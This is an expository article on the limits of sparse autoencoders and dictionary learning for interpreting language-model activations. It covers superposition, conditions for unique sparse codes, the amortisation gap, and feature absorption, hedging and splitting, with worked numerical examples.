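# Limits of sparse dictionary learning for interpretability: non-identifiability, the linear representation assumption and curved manifolds

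## What sparse dictionaries are meant to recover

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that represent each data point as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. Since about 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, have widely applied these methods to the internal activity of language models. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the recorded activity of a larger one. They hope that each pattern stands for one concept that the larger network uses, such as "written in French" or "Tuesday". Researchers disagree about whether the patterns are part of how the network works or artifacts of the method.

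### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers record activations at several places. One is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Another is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.

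A neuron is one coordinate of the vector inside an MLP block. Neurons seemed like the natural place to look for concepts because the block applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes those axes special. The residual stream has no special axes, because multiplying its vectors by an invertible matrix and applying the inverse in the weights that read from it gives essentially the same model.

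Some neurons match a single recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active, we can't tell from that alone which of its triggers is present.

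The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A feature here is a unit that the model itself is presumed to use. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in a small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, it had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature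 was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon example shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour. A negative bias followed by the ReLU can remove this reading. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and may be too large for the bias to cancel. This seldom happens when features are rarely active, so the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to interference.

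The features in the toy network are known because the experimenters put them there. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to mix concepts for other reasons.

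### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, an activation is the sum of a few features out of a great many. Finding the features then means finding a set of directions such that any activation can be rebuilt from a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this as sparse dictionary learning, a problem Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex might encode natural images.

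In sparse dictionary learning, the dictionary is a set of directions, and each direction is an atom. The sparse code for an input lists the amount of each atom, and nearly all of these amounts are zero. In an SAE, each entry of the code is a latent, a learned unit that is active or inactive.

A made-up example in three dimensions shows the idea. Let one atom stand for "written in French" and point along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let another stand for "a day of the week" and point along (0, 0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1. The token "mardi", French for Tuesday, might then have this activation:

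(1.8, 3.6, 1.6) = 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8)

If the dictionary holds five atoms and these are the first two, the sparse code is (3, 2, 0, 0, 0). This code is hard to recover from the activation. Projecting the activation onto the French atom gives 3.96 instead of 3, because the two atoms have an inner product of 0.48 and the day-of-the-week part adds 2 × 0.48 = 0.96. With five atoms in three dimensions, there may also be other ways to write the same activation, and a sum of only a few atoms is unique only under certain conditions.

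An SAE learns the atoms and the reading procedure together. Its encoder turns the activation x into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here b is a learned offset and W is the encoder matrix, with one row per latent. D is the decoder matrix, whose columns are the atoms. The function σ makes the code sparse by setting most entries to zero. The rows of W need not equal the atoms, so training can tilt the row for "French" away from the direction for days of the week and remove much of the leakage. In the classic version the training procedure adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a large sample of activations:

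loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all the latent values, and a larger constant λ allows more error in return for a smaller total. Neither term measures whether an atom matches a concept or makes sense to a person, and interpretability is supposed to follow from sparsity.

Researchers penalise the sum of the latent values as a substitute for the number of active latents, which changes only in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. An SAE could lower this penalty without making the code any sparser by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every atom to match. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each atom at 1.

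Bricken and colleagues trained such SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activations, and mainly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. Older dictionary learning algorithms solve a separate optimisation problem for each data point, which is too slow at that scale. Bricken and colleagues also worried that such algorithms might be too strong and recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE encoder does about as much computation as an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly use any feature the encoder finds. But Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the encoder's single near-linear step is probably too weak to find the best sparse code, even when the dictionary is already correct.

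Later variants mostly change how the code becomes sparse:

- The L1 SAE uses a ReLU for σ together with the penalty above. The penalty also pulls down latent values that ought to be large, an error that researchers call shrinkage.
- In a TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, σ keeps the k largest values for each activation and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
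- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, spreads the same budget over a batch of activations, and in their tests some inputs used a single latent while others used more than 80.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly, with an approximate gradient to get around the jumps.
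- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activation on its own, which pushes general concepts into the smallest dictionary.

All five variants share the decoder x̂ = Dz + b, so they can express only an offset plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, however they choose the latent values.

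### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes an activation but does not explain how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE (an encoder, a sparse code and a linear decoder), but it is trained to predict a component's output from its input, rather than to reconstruct that input. The component is usually an MLP block, and each latent links a pattern in the block's input to a direction in its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that takes its input from one layer helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

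A crosscoder takes in activations from several layers, adds their encodings into a shared code, and is trained to reconstruct the activations at all of those layers from that code. Each layer has its own decoder, so a latent has a separate atom at every layer. If a feature persists through ten layers, ten separate SAEs would each need a latent for it, whereas a crosscoder can in principle use one. Researchers also train crosscoders on activations from two models, with a shared code and a decoder for each model, to see which latents help reconstruct both models' activations.

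### Three claims about activations

The case for all these tools rests on three claims that writers often treat as one: activations are sums of features, only a few features are active at once, and each feature is a single fixed direction that the model scales up or down.

Elhage and colleagues distinguished decomposability, the property that one can describe an activation in terms of features that make sense independently of one another, from linearity, the property that features correspond to directions. Their definition of a linear representation still combines two claims, that an activation is a sum of feature terms and that each term has one fixed direction. Sparsity is a separate condition that makes superposition workable.

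Any of the claims can fail while the others hold. A model might place the seven days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane and add the result to a "French" direction. Its activations are sums, and few features are active at once, but no single direction represents the day of the week. Another model might have several hundred directions active on every token. The claims about sums and directions hold, but there are few short codes for a method to find. Additivity fails if the two concepts in "mardi" interact, so that its activation differs from the French part plus the Tuesday part.

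An SAE assumes all three claims. Its decoder can produce only sums of fixed directions, and the penalty or limit on active latents favours sparse codes whatever the data. Training therefore returns a dictionary even if one of the claims is false, and a low reconstruction error does not show that they are all true. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited size could fill the space with atoms and reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent each, without revealing any structure.

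The evidence for the three claims is uneven. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which this is true of only some concepts. They report good support for the weak version but substantial counterexamples to the strong one.

### Three standards of success

People who disagree about whether SAEs work are often applying different tests. The most demanding test is whether the atoms are the model's true features. Applying it requires believing that such features exist and having some idea of what they are. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input, including mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a model discovers that people have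 not. They settled provisionally on the third, properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of the former. Experiments on synthetic data avoid this question because the experimenter chooses the features in advance, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

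A second standard, which can be applied without knowing the true features, is whether training the SAE twice gives the same result. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce approximately the same dictionary and approximately the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. The definition requires both because two SAEs can learn the same atoms and still use different ones to describe the same input.

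They describe this kind of agreement as a prerequisite for finding the truth. If two runs give incompatible dictionaries, they cannot both be the model's complete set of features. Each could still contain some genuine features, for instance if the dictionary is too small to hold them all and each run finds a different subset. Agreement does not prove that a dictionary is correct, because if the loss favours a wrong one, every run may arrive at it.

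The third standard is usefulness. Gao and colleagues say the end goal is to find features that help with applications, not to improve reconstruction. They used 61 labelled datasets to test whether single latents could pick out known properties such as sentiment. They also tested whether short explanations could predict when a latent is active, and measured how much performance the model lost when reconstructions replaced its real activations. Even with a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

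A sparse dictionary can be useful even if its latents differ between training runs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka training produces early latents that are general and do well in tests of detecting and removing concepts, but notes that nothing guarantees another run will produce the same ones. The difference may not matter for a filter that only has to flag French text.

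The dispute over sparse dictionaries is mostly about the first two standards. A critic can accept that a latent reliably detects French text and that increasing its activation makes the model write French, but still doubt that the latent matches a unit in the model itself or that a second training run would find it.

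## When a sparse decomposition is unique

A sparse decomposition is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it uniquely, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. Whether a second SAE training run would find the same latents depends partly on this property. Identifiability can fail even with a fixed dictionary, because one activation may have several sparse codes. It can also fail when the dictionary is unknown, because several dictionaries may fit the whole collection of activations equally well.

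### Two codes for one point

Take three atoms of length 1 in the plane and name them after compass directions:

east = (1, 0), north = (0, 1), north-east = (1, 1)/√2

The point (2, 1) then has two exact codes:

(2, 1) = 2 × east + 1 × north

(2, 1) = 1 × east + √2 × north-east

Both codes use two atoms in positive amounts and leave no error, so the loss of a TopK SAE with k = 2 is the same for both. An L1 penalty breaks the tie, because the amounts add up to 3 in the code with north and to about 2.41 in the code with north-east. But the penalty would be lower for the code with north-east even if the network had built the point from east and north.

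The ambiguity arises because the atoms are linearly dependent: east + north − √2 × north-east = 0. Adding a multiple of this combination to a code changes the code but not the point it represents. In any dictionary, if two codes with k active atoms each give the same point, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the dictionary maps that difference to zero. So if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, no point can have two such codes. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, so the condition for unique codes is spark > 2k. The compass dictionary has spark 3, so its one-atom codes are unique but its two-atom codes are not.

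Taken literally, the spark condition is easy to satisfy. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) notes that almost every dictionary meets it once the space has at least 2k dimensions. An SAE with 40 active latents (k = 40) therefore needs only 80 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 of a typical activation space. However, there is no known efficient method for checking whether any given dictionary meets the condition.

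The condition also applies only to exact reconstruction. If the north-east atom is tilted slightly out of the plane, so that it points along (1, 1, 0.1), the three atoms become independent and (2, 1, 0) has a single exact code. But the east atom plus 1.42 times the tilted atom gives (2, 1, 0.1), which is off by less than 5% of the point's length. SAEs make much larger errors. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, after scaling them to length 1. The average squared error was 0.166, so a typical error was about 40% of the activation's length.

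### Coherence and restricted isometry

One of two stronger conditions uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Mutual coherence gives a lower bound on the spark. If a combination of s atoms adds up to zero, the atom with the largest coefficient must be cancelled by the other s − 1. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so s must be at least 1 + 1/μ. Codes with k active atoms are therefore unique whenever μ(2k − 1) < 1. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the looser condition μ(k − 1) < 1, which does not guarantee uniqueness. The compass dictionary has μ = 0.71 and satisfies this condition at k = 2, but (2, 1) still has two codes.

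Coherence is easy to compute by comparing atoms in pairs, but the guarantee is too strict to be of much use for SAEs. Among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an inner product of at least 0.033 (the Welch bound), so even the best dictionary of this size is guaranteed unique codes only up to 15 active atoms. Trained dictionaries can have much higher coherence. ReLU and TopK latents cannot be negative, and Nelson and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that such SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which pushes μ close to 1. Codes may still be unique when a dictionary fails the test, because low coherence is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

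The restricted isometry property (RIP) comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. It requires a constant δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. Every small group of atoms must then be roughly perpendicular, which excludes near-dependence as well as exact dependence. It also limits the damage from reconstruction error: if two codes give points a distance r apart, the codes themselves differ by at most r/√(1 − δ). In the tilted example, the two codes differ by 2.0 while their reconstructions differ by 0.1. So 1 − δ is at most 0.0025, and a small error in the reconstruction can correspond to an error 20 times larger in the code.

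Random dictionaries usually satisfy the restricted isometry property if the space has enough dimensions for the sparsity level. A learned dictionary may not, and checking directly is infeasible because it means testing every set of 80 atoms, and 4,096 atoms form more than 10¹⁶⁹ such sets.

### Recovering the dictionary

These results assume that the right dictionary is already known. An SAE has to learn it, so uniqueness depends as much on the data as on the atoms. If east and north only ever occur together, in varying amounts, the data fill the plane, and any two non-parallel directions in it can reconstruct every point with two atoms. The spark condition doesn't rule this out, because east and north are linearly independent.

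Variety in which atoms occur together resolves the ambiguity. Suppose there are three independent atoms a, b and c, with two active at a time. Points built from a and b lie in one plane, points built from a and c lie in another, and the two planes meet along the line spanned by a. With k active atoms, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces. If two active sets share exactly one atom, their subspaces still intersect in that atom's line.

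*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proved an early uniqueness theorem of this kind. The theorem requires every possible set of k atoms to occur in at least k + 1 samples, with no accidental alignments between samples. Both the true dictionary and its rival must also satisfy the spark condition. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed the restrictions on the rival. Let C be the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. If the data contain kC samples from each set of k atoms, then at least k of the samples from any one set must share an active set in the rival dictionary, because the rival has only C possible sets. Those k samples span the same subspace in both dictionaries. Since the subspaces match in this way for every set, the atoms must also match, up to order and scale.

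The sample sizes in these theorems are extremely large. Hillar and Sommer also showed that k + 1 samples for each set of k atoms are enough if the amounts are random. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, this is still about 10⁹⁸ samples, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 512 million. The theorems show only that these sample sizes are sufficient, so far fewer samples may be enough.

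Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, showed that a multiple of n log n samples is enough to identify the dictionary when it has exactly as many atoms as dimensions, n, the data contain no noise and the active sets are random. Each atom has a list of coefficients, one for each sample. Different atoms are active on mostly different samples, so mixing two lists produces one with more nonzero entries. The true lists are therefore the sparsest that anyone can extract from the data. The paper also gives an algorithm that provably finds them in reasonable time if at most about √n atoms are active at once. These results don't cover dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

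Garfinkle and Hillar do cover that case. They also allow noise, with an error in the recovered atoms that grows in proportion to it. Their result requires far fewer combinations of atoms: a suitable family of active sets is enough if, for every atom, the sets that contain it share no other atom. For example, if the atoms are arranged in a ring and only runs of k neighbours are active together, the result requires m different sets instead of every possible one. It still requires a huge number of samples from each set, and they describe the number actually necessary as an open problem.

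This condition is a good guide to which concepts should cause trouble. "Monday" and "Tuesday" never describe the same token, and that does no harm. But if the model has a feature for "day of the week" as well as one for "Tuesday", every set that contains "Tuesday" also contains "day of the week", and the condition fails. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write out the resulting ambiguity. Let p and t be the amounts of the two features on some token. For any positive number λ,

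p × day + t × Tuesday = (p + λt) × day + t × (Tuesday − λ × day)

The right-hand side uses a different atom for "Tuesday" but gives the same activation, with the same latents active on the same tokens. We therefore can't tell which version the model uses from the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Language has many such hierarchies, so this is probably the most common way for real data to violate the classical conditions.

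### Carrying the theory over to autoencoders

Recovering the dictionary does not determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary and prove that, for any continuous encoder that activates at most k of its atoms, another such encoder reconstructs the data equally accurately but activates different atoms on some inputs. The theorem assumes that the data make some use of the part of the space where the codes are ambiguous. The construction is a larger version of the compass example. It starts with k perpendicular atoms and adds two more in the plane of the last two, so either pair spans that plane.

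The dictionary in the proof is very strange because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, it would leave out 728 of the 768 dimensions of a Pythia-160M activation. The theorem shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but not how often trained SAEs have this problem. Garfinkle and Hillar give a milder example with six atoms in five dimensions, made up of five perpendicular atoms e₁ to e₅ and a sixth, v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. If the six are arranged in a ring and the data contain only combinations of neighbouring pairs, the data determine the whole dictionary. But v − e₅ and e₁ + e₃ are the same point, so a method that allows negative coefficients has two codes for it.

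Since RIP would rule out such cases but nobody can check it, Nelson and colleagues weaken it. The full property covers every set of 2k atoms, including sets that the data never activate. Their approximate version draws two inputs at random, pools the atoms in their two codes, and requires near-isometry only for the pool. To measure how close a dictionary comes, they take the matrix of inner products among the pooled atoms. Its eigenvalues λᵢ would all equal 1 if the atoms were perpendicular. For a pool S, the score is the average squared deviation from 1, which for atoms of length 1 is also a sum of squared overlaps:

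R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)² = (1/|S|) Σ ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩², summing the overlaps over all i ≠ j

The compass dictionary scores 0.67. To save computation, Nelson and colleagues take the 2k latents with the largest values before the sparsifying step for each input, instead of drawing pairs of inputs. This should give an unusually bad pool. Their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10, so atoms with large values on the same input overlap more than random directions would.

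The score is limited as evidence because it averages over the eigenvalues, whereas the isometry condition depends on the worst one. In a pool of 80 atoms, an exact linear dependence produces one eigenvalue of zero, which adds only 0.0125 to the score. Nelson and colleagues reduced the score to 0.114 by penalising it during training, but a dictionary with that score could still contain a dependence that makes codes ambiguous.

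Their main positive result, a near-identifiability theorem, compares two SAEs with the same number of atoms and the same k. The atoms match one to one, up to small errors and changes of sign, and the codes nearly agree, if the following holds for both:

- The approximate isometry condition holds with some δ below 1.
- For every atom, there are two observed codes that have that atom in common and no other, and any two atoms also appear in some pair of codes that have no atom in common.
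- Whenever a set of k atoms is active, their amounts vary freely enough to fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions.
- The activations have bounded length, and the reconstruction error stays below a certain threshold on every input.
- The amounts in each code are the best possible ones for the atoms it uses.

The disagreement between the two SAEs shrinks to zero along with the reconstruction error. The proof adds tolerances to Hillar and Sommer's argument. It matches the subspaces of the two SAEs, then intersects them to find the atoms.

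The assumption about volume replaced one that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the problem while translating the core of the proof into Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer. The original assumption guaranteed k sufficiently different samples for each active set in one SAE, but the proof needs k such samples that also share an active set in the other SAE. A region of positive volume is large enough to contain them. They also found from the translation that they could drop the assumption about best amounts and the part about codes with no atom in common.

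The repaired assumption could still fail if the activations in some region vary in fewer than k independent ways. Nelson and colleagues regard this case as pathological, but it may not be so rare for a TopK SAE, which uses 40 latents on every token even when there is little to describe.

The error threshold is a bigger obstacle. It falls as k grows, and for k = 40 and activations of length 1 it is at most of the order of 0.01, even with perpendicular atoms. The typical error on Pythia-160M was about 0.4. So the theorem doesn't apply to any of the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on real activations, although it explains what would make two SAEs agree. They also don't claim that an SAE satisfying the isometry condition has found the true features, or that its stability would carry over to other data.

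### Rivals of a different size

Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once, so a rival dictionary might differ in both numbers. The classical theorems mostly fix these numbers, but Peng and colleagues let them vary. They assume that there are M atoms such that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of them with positive coefficients. They also assume the lower half of RIP, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Finally, they assume that every possible set of K atoms occurs together in the data, with freely varying coefficients.

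Under these conditions, their Theorem 1 restricts any rival dictionary that is also well-behaved and reproduces every activation exactly. The rival needs at least K active atoms on some input. If it has M atoms and never uses more than K at a time, it is the original dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than M atoms, it must use at least 2K of them on some input. If the original has 4,096 atoms with 40 active, a rival with even one fewer atom must use at least 80 on some input.

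Peng and colleagues explain the drawback with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by coining "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so they would have saved nothing.

The proof is based on which rival atoms are needed to build each original atom. Suppose the rival dictionary never uses more than 2K − 1 atoms at a time. Because the data are rich, any K original atoms can be built from a single active set in the rival, so together they need at most 2K − 1 rival atoms. Any group of up to 2K original atoms is also linearly independent, so it needs at least as many rival atoms as it has members. Peng and colleagues show that these two facts make it possible to pair every original atom with a different rival atom. The rival therefore has at least M atoms, as many as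 the original.

They also prove that, for almost every choice of M original atoms in d dimensions, an exact alternative dictionary with fewer atoms, M′ > d, needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them active on some input. This minimum rises as more atoms are removed. Removing a fifth of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions would raise it above 150.

These strong conclusions depend on the theorem's assumption that a rich, well-behaved sparse dictionary exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove this, and add that one might even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption. Richness is certainly false if taken literally, because it would require tokens that are Monday and Tuesday at once, and tokens that are Tuesday without being a day of the week. SAEs are also far from achieving exactness. And the theorem doesn't rule out rival dictionaries that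 have more than M atoms and use K or more of them at a time, which matters because researchers keep training larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in a separate result, the recovery principle, which they tested on trained SAEs.

### The amortisation gap

Even if every activation has exactly one best code, an SAE may not find it. An SAE uses one trained encoder for every input, which is called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes the dictionary allows.

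The linear step of a one-layer encoder cannot separate all the atoms in a dictionary D when they outnumber the dimensions. Leaving out the offsets, the encoder's weights W map an activation x = Dz to WDz before the sparsifying step, so a perfectly clean reading would require WD to be the identity matrix. With m atoms in n dimensions, WD has rank at most n and the identity has rank m, so when m > n some latents always respond to other latents' atoms. If we scale the encoder so that each latent responds with strength 1 to its own atom, the squares of its responses to all the other atoms sum to at least m/n − 1 on average across latents, or about 4.3 for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. Each atom contributes very little of this, but 40 atoms active at once can produce a false reading larger than a true one, and the sparsifying step then keeps the wrong latent.

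Nelson and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic data, which they generated from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions with 40 active. They trained several SAEs whose latents could take negative values, matched their atoms, and compared which ones were active on the same inputs. With the SAEs' own encoders, the overlap between active sets (shared atoms divided by all atoms that either SAE used) was 0.49. It rose to 0.91 when they kept the same dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks one atom at a time and refits after each choice. The dictionaries therefore allowed nearly consistent codes, but the encoders did not produce them. An encoder that makes five passes, feeding its code back in each time, raised the overlap to 0.997 and cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001.

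On Pythia-160M, by contrast, the overlap was higher with the encoders than with matching pursuit. It was 0.40 against 0.35 for ordinary TopK SAEs, and 0.63 against 0.40 for SAEs with negative values. The five-pass encoder again reduced the reconstruction error, but its codes agreed less between runs than those of the one-layer encoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies mostly in optimisation during training.

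Matching pursuit also does not always find the best code. The point (1, 1, 0) is exactly east plus north, but matching pursuit would start with the tilted north-east atom, whose reading is 1.41, compared with 1 for each of the correct atoms. It would therefore miss the exact two-atom code. Real dictionaries may also allow many nearly equally good codes for the same activation. A weak encoder might then agree with its twin more often because it can reach fewer of those codes. If so, closing the amortisation gap would improve the reconstruction without making the codes more stable.

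## Wrong features that the training objective rewards

Even when a network builds its activations from a few fixed directions, the dictionary with the lowest loss may contain different directions. For example, the L1 penalty for the point (2, 1) is lower when the code uses a blended north-east atom, even if the network built the point from east and north.

### Feature absorption and splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that SAEs learn such blends when one feature implies another. Suppose a model has a parent feature, "starts with a", and a child feature, "apple", with perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ of length 1. Every "apple" token starts with a, so its activation is a₁ + a₂. The activation for "ant" is just a₁, if we ignore its other features. An SAE can then lower its loss as follows:

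1. With the correct atoms, a₁ and a₂, both latents are active on "apple" with value 1, so the L1 cost is 2.
2. If the child's atom changes to a₁ + a₂, the child latent can reconstruct "apple" on its own.
3. The parent latent must now be inactive on "apple", or the reconstruction would include a₁ twice. An encoder row of a₁ − a₂ achieves this, since it gives 1 on "ant" and 0 on "apple".

The reconstruction is still perfect, but "apple" now needs one active latent instead of two. Its L1 penalty falls to 1, or to about 1.41 if the SAE keeps its atoms at length 1. The parent latent still looks like a detector for words that start with "a", but it does not activate on "apple". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

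They also proved that the loss decreases steadily along a path from the correct dictionary to the absorbed one. On this path, the child's atom is a₂ + δa₁ and the parent's encoder row is a₁ − δa₂, with δ increasing from 0 to 1. The reconstruction stays exact while the penalty falls. Gradient descent can therefore move towards full absorption without the loss ever rising.

Absorption is a special case of an ambiguity that affects all feature hierarchies. If the parent and child have atoms a₁ and a₂ and are present in amounts z₁ and z₂, replacing a₂ with a₂ − λa₁ and z₁ with z₁ + λz₂ leaves the activation unchanged. The activations therefore don't determine how much of the parent's direction belongs in the child's atom, or how active the parent latent should be when the child is present. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ, which lowers the parent latent's value and can bring it to zero.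 With perpendicular features and atoms scaled to length 1, the L1 penalty is z₁ + z₂(λ + √(1 + λ²)), which falls as λ falls, so it favours absorption. But latent values can't be negative, and Peng and colleagues point out that this rules out a negative λ if the child can be much stronger than the parent.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's atom but learned the other two features correctly. If the parent's strength varied, the parent latent stayed weakly active to correct the total. Its value was 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and it fell to 0 when the parent's strength was 0.75. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy.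 When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's value was only 0.67 on inputs with both.

The same pattern appears in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. To test whether the "short" latent carried the missing information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from an activation, to detect words starting with S. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference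 for the correct first letter. This effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the atom.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The paper's count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described earlier, is often less harmful than absorption. A larger SAE has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for tokens starting with "l" and with "L". Together these still cover the concept, and both are easy to recognise, whereas absorption leaves arbitrary exceptions in a latent that looks general. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active latents. It can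 also occur because a concept lies on a curve.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If the dictionary is too small for both latents, the reconstruction term rewards a different kind of blend, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls feature hedging.

In one experiment, an SAE with a single latent was trained on two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs, and the second on a fifth of those and never alone. The latent learned the first feature's direction plus about a quarter as much of the second's. If it had learned only the first direction, the SAE would have missed the second feature on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting toward the second feature adds a little error when the first occurs alone but removes more when both occur, which lowers the average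 to about 0.038. A stronger L1 penalty does not correct the tilt, because the tilt does not make the latent active more often.

When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the missing feature. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the SAE's offset included the missing feature at a strength equal to its frequency.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old atoms had been mixing in features that had no latents of their own, they should shift as the new latents take over those features. On Gemma-2-2b, the old atoms moved along the new ones more than along random directions at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, though the effect was much smaller in the larger dictionaries.

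Enlarging the dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because they reduce absorption but their small inner dictionaries increase hedging.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature can blend features if it cannot activate enough latents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the features exactly, but one with an average of 5 blended correlated features in every latent. The blended dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary when it was also limited to an average of 5 active latents. Researchers often judge SAEs by their error at a given number of active latents, which here would lead them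 to choose the blended dictionary over the true one.

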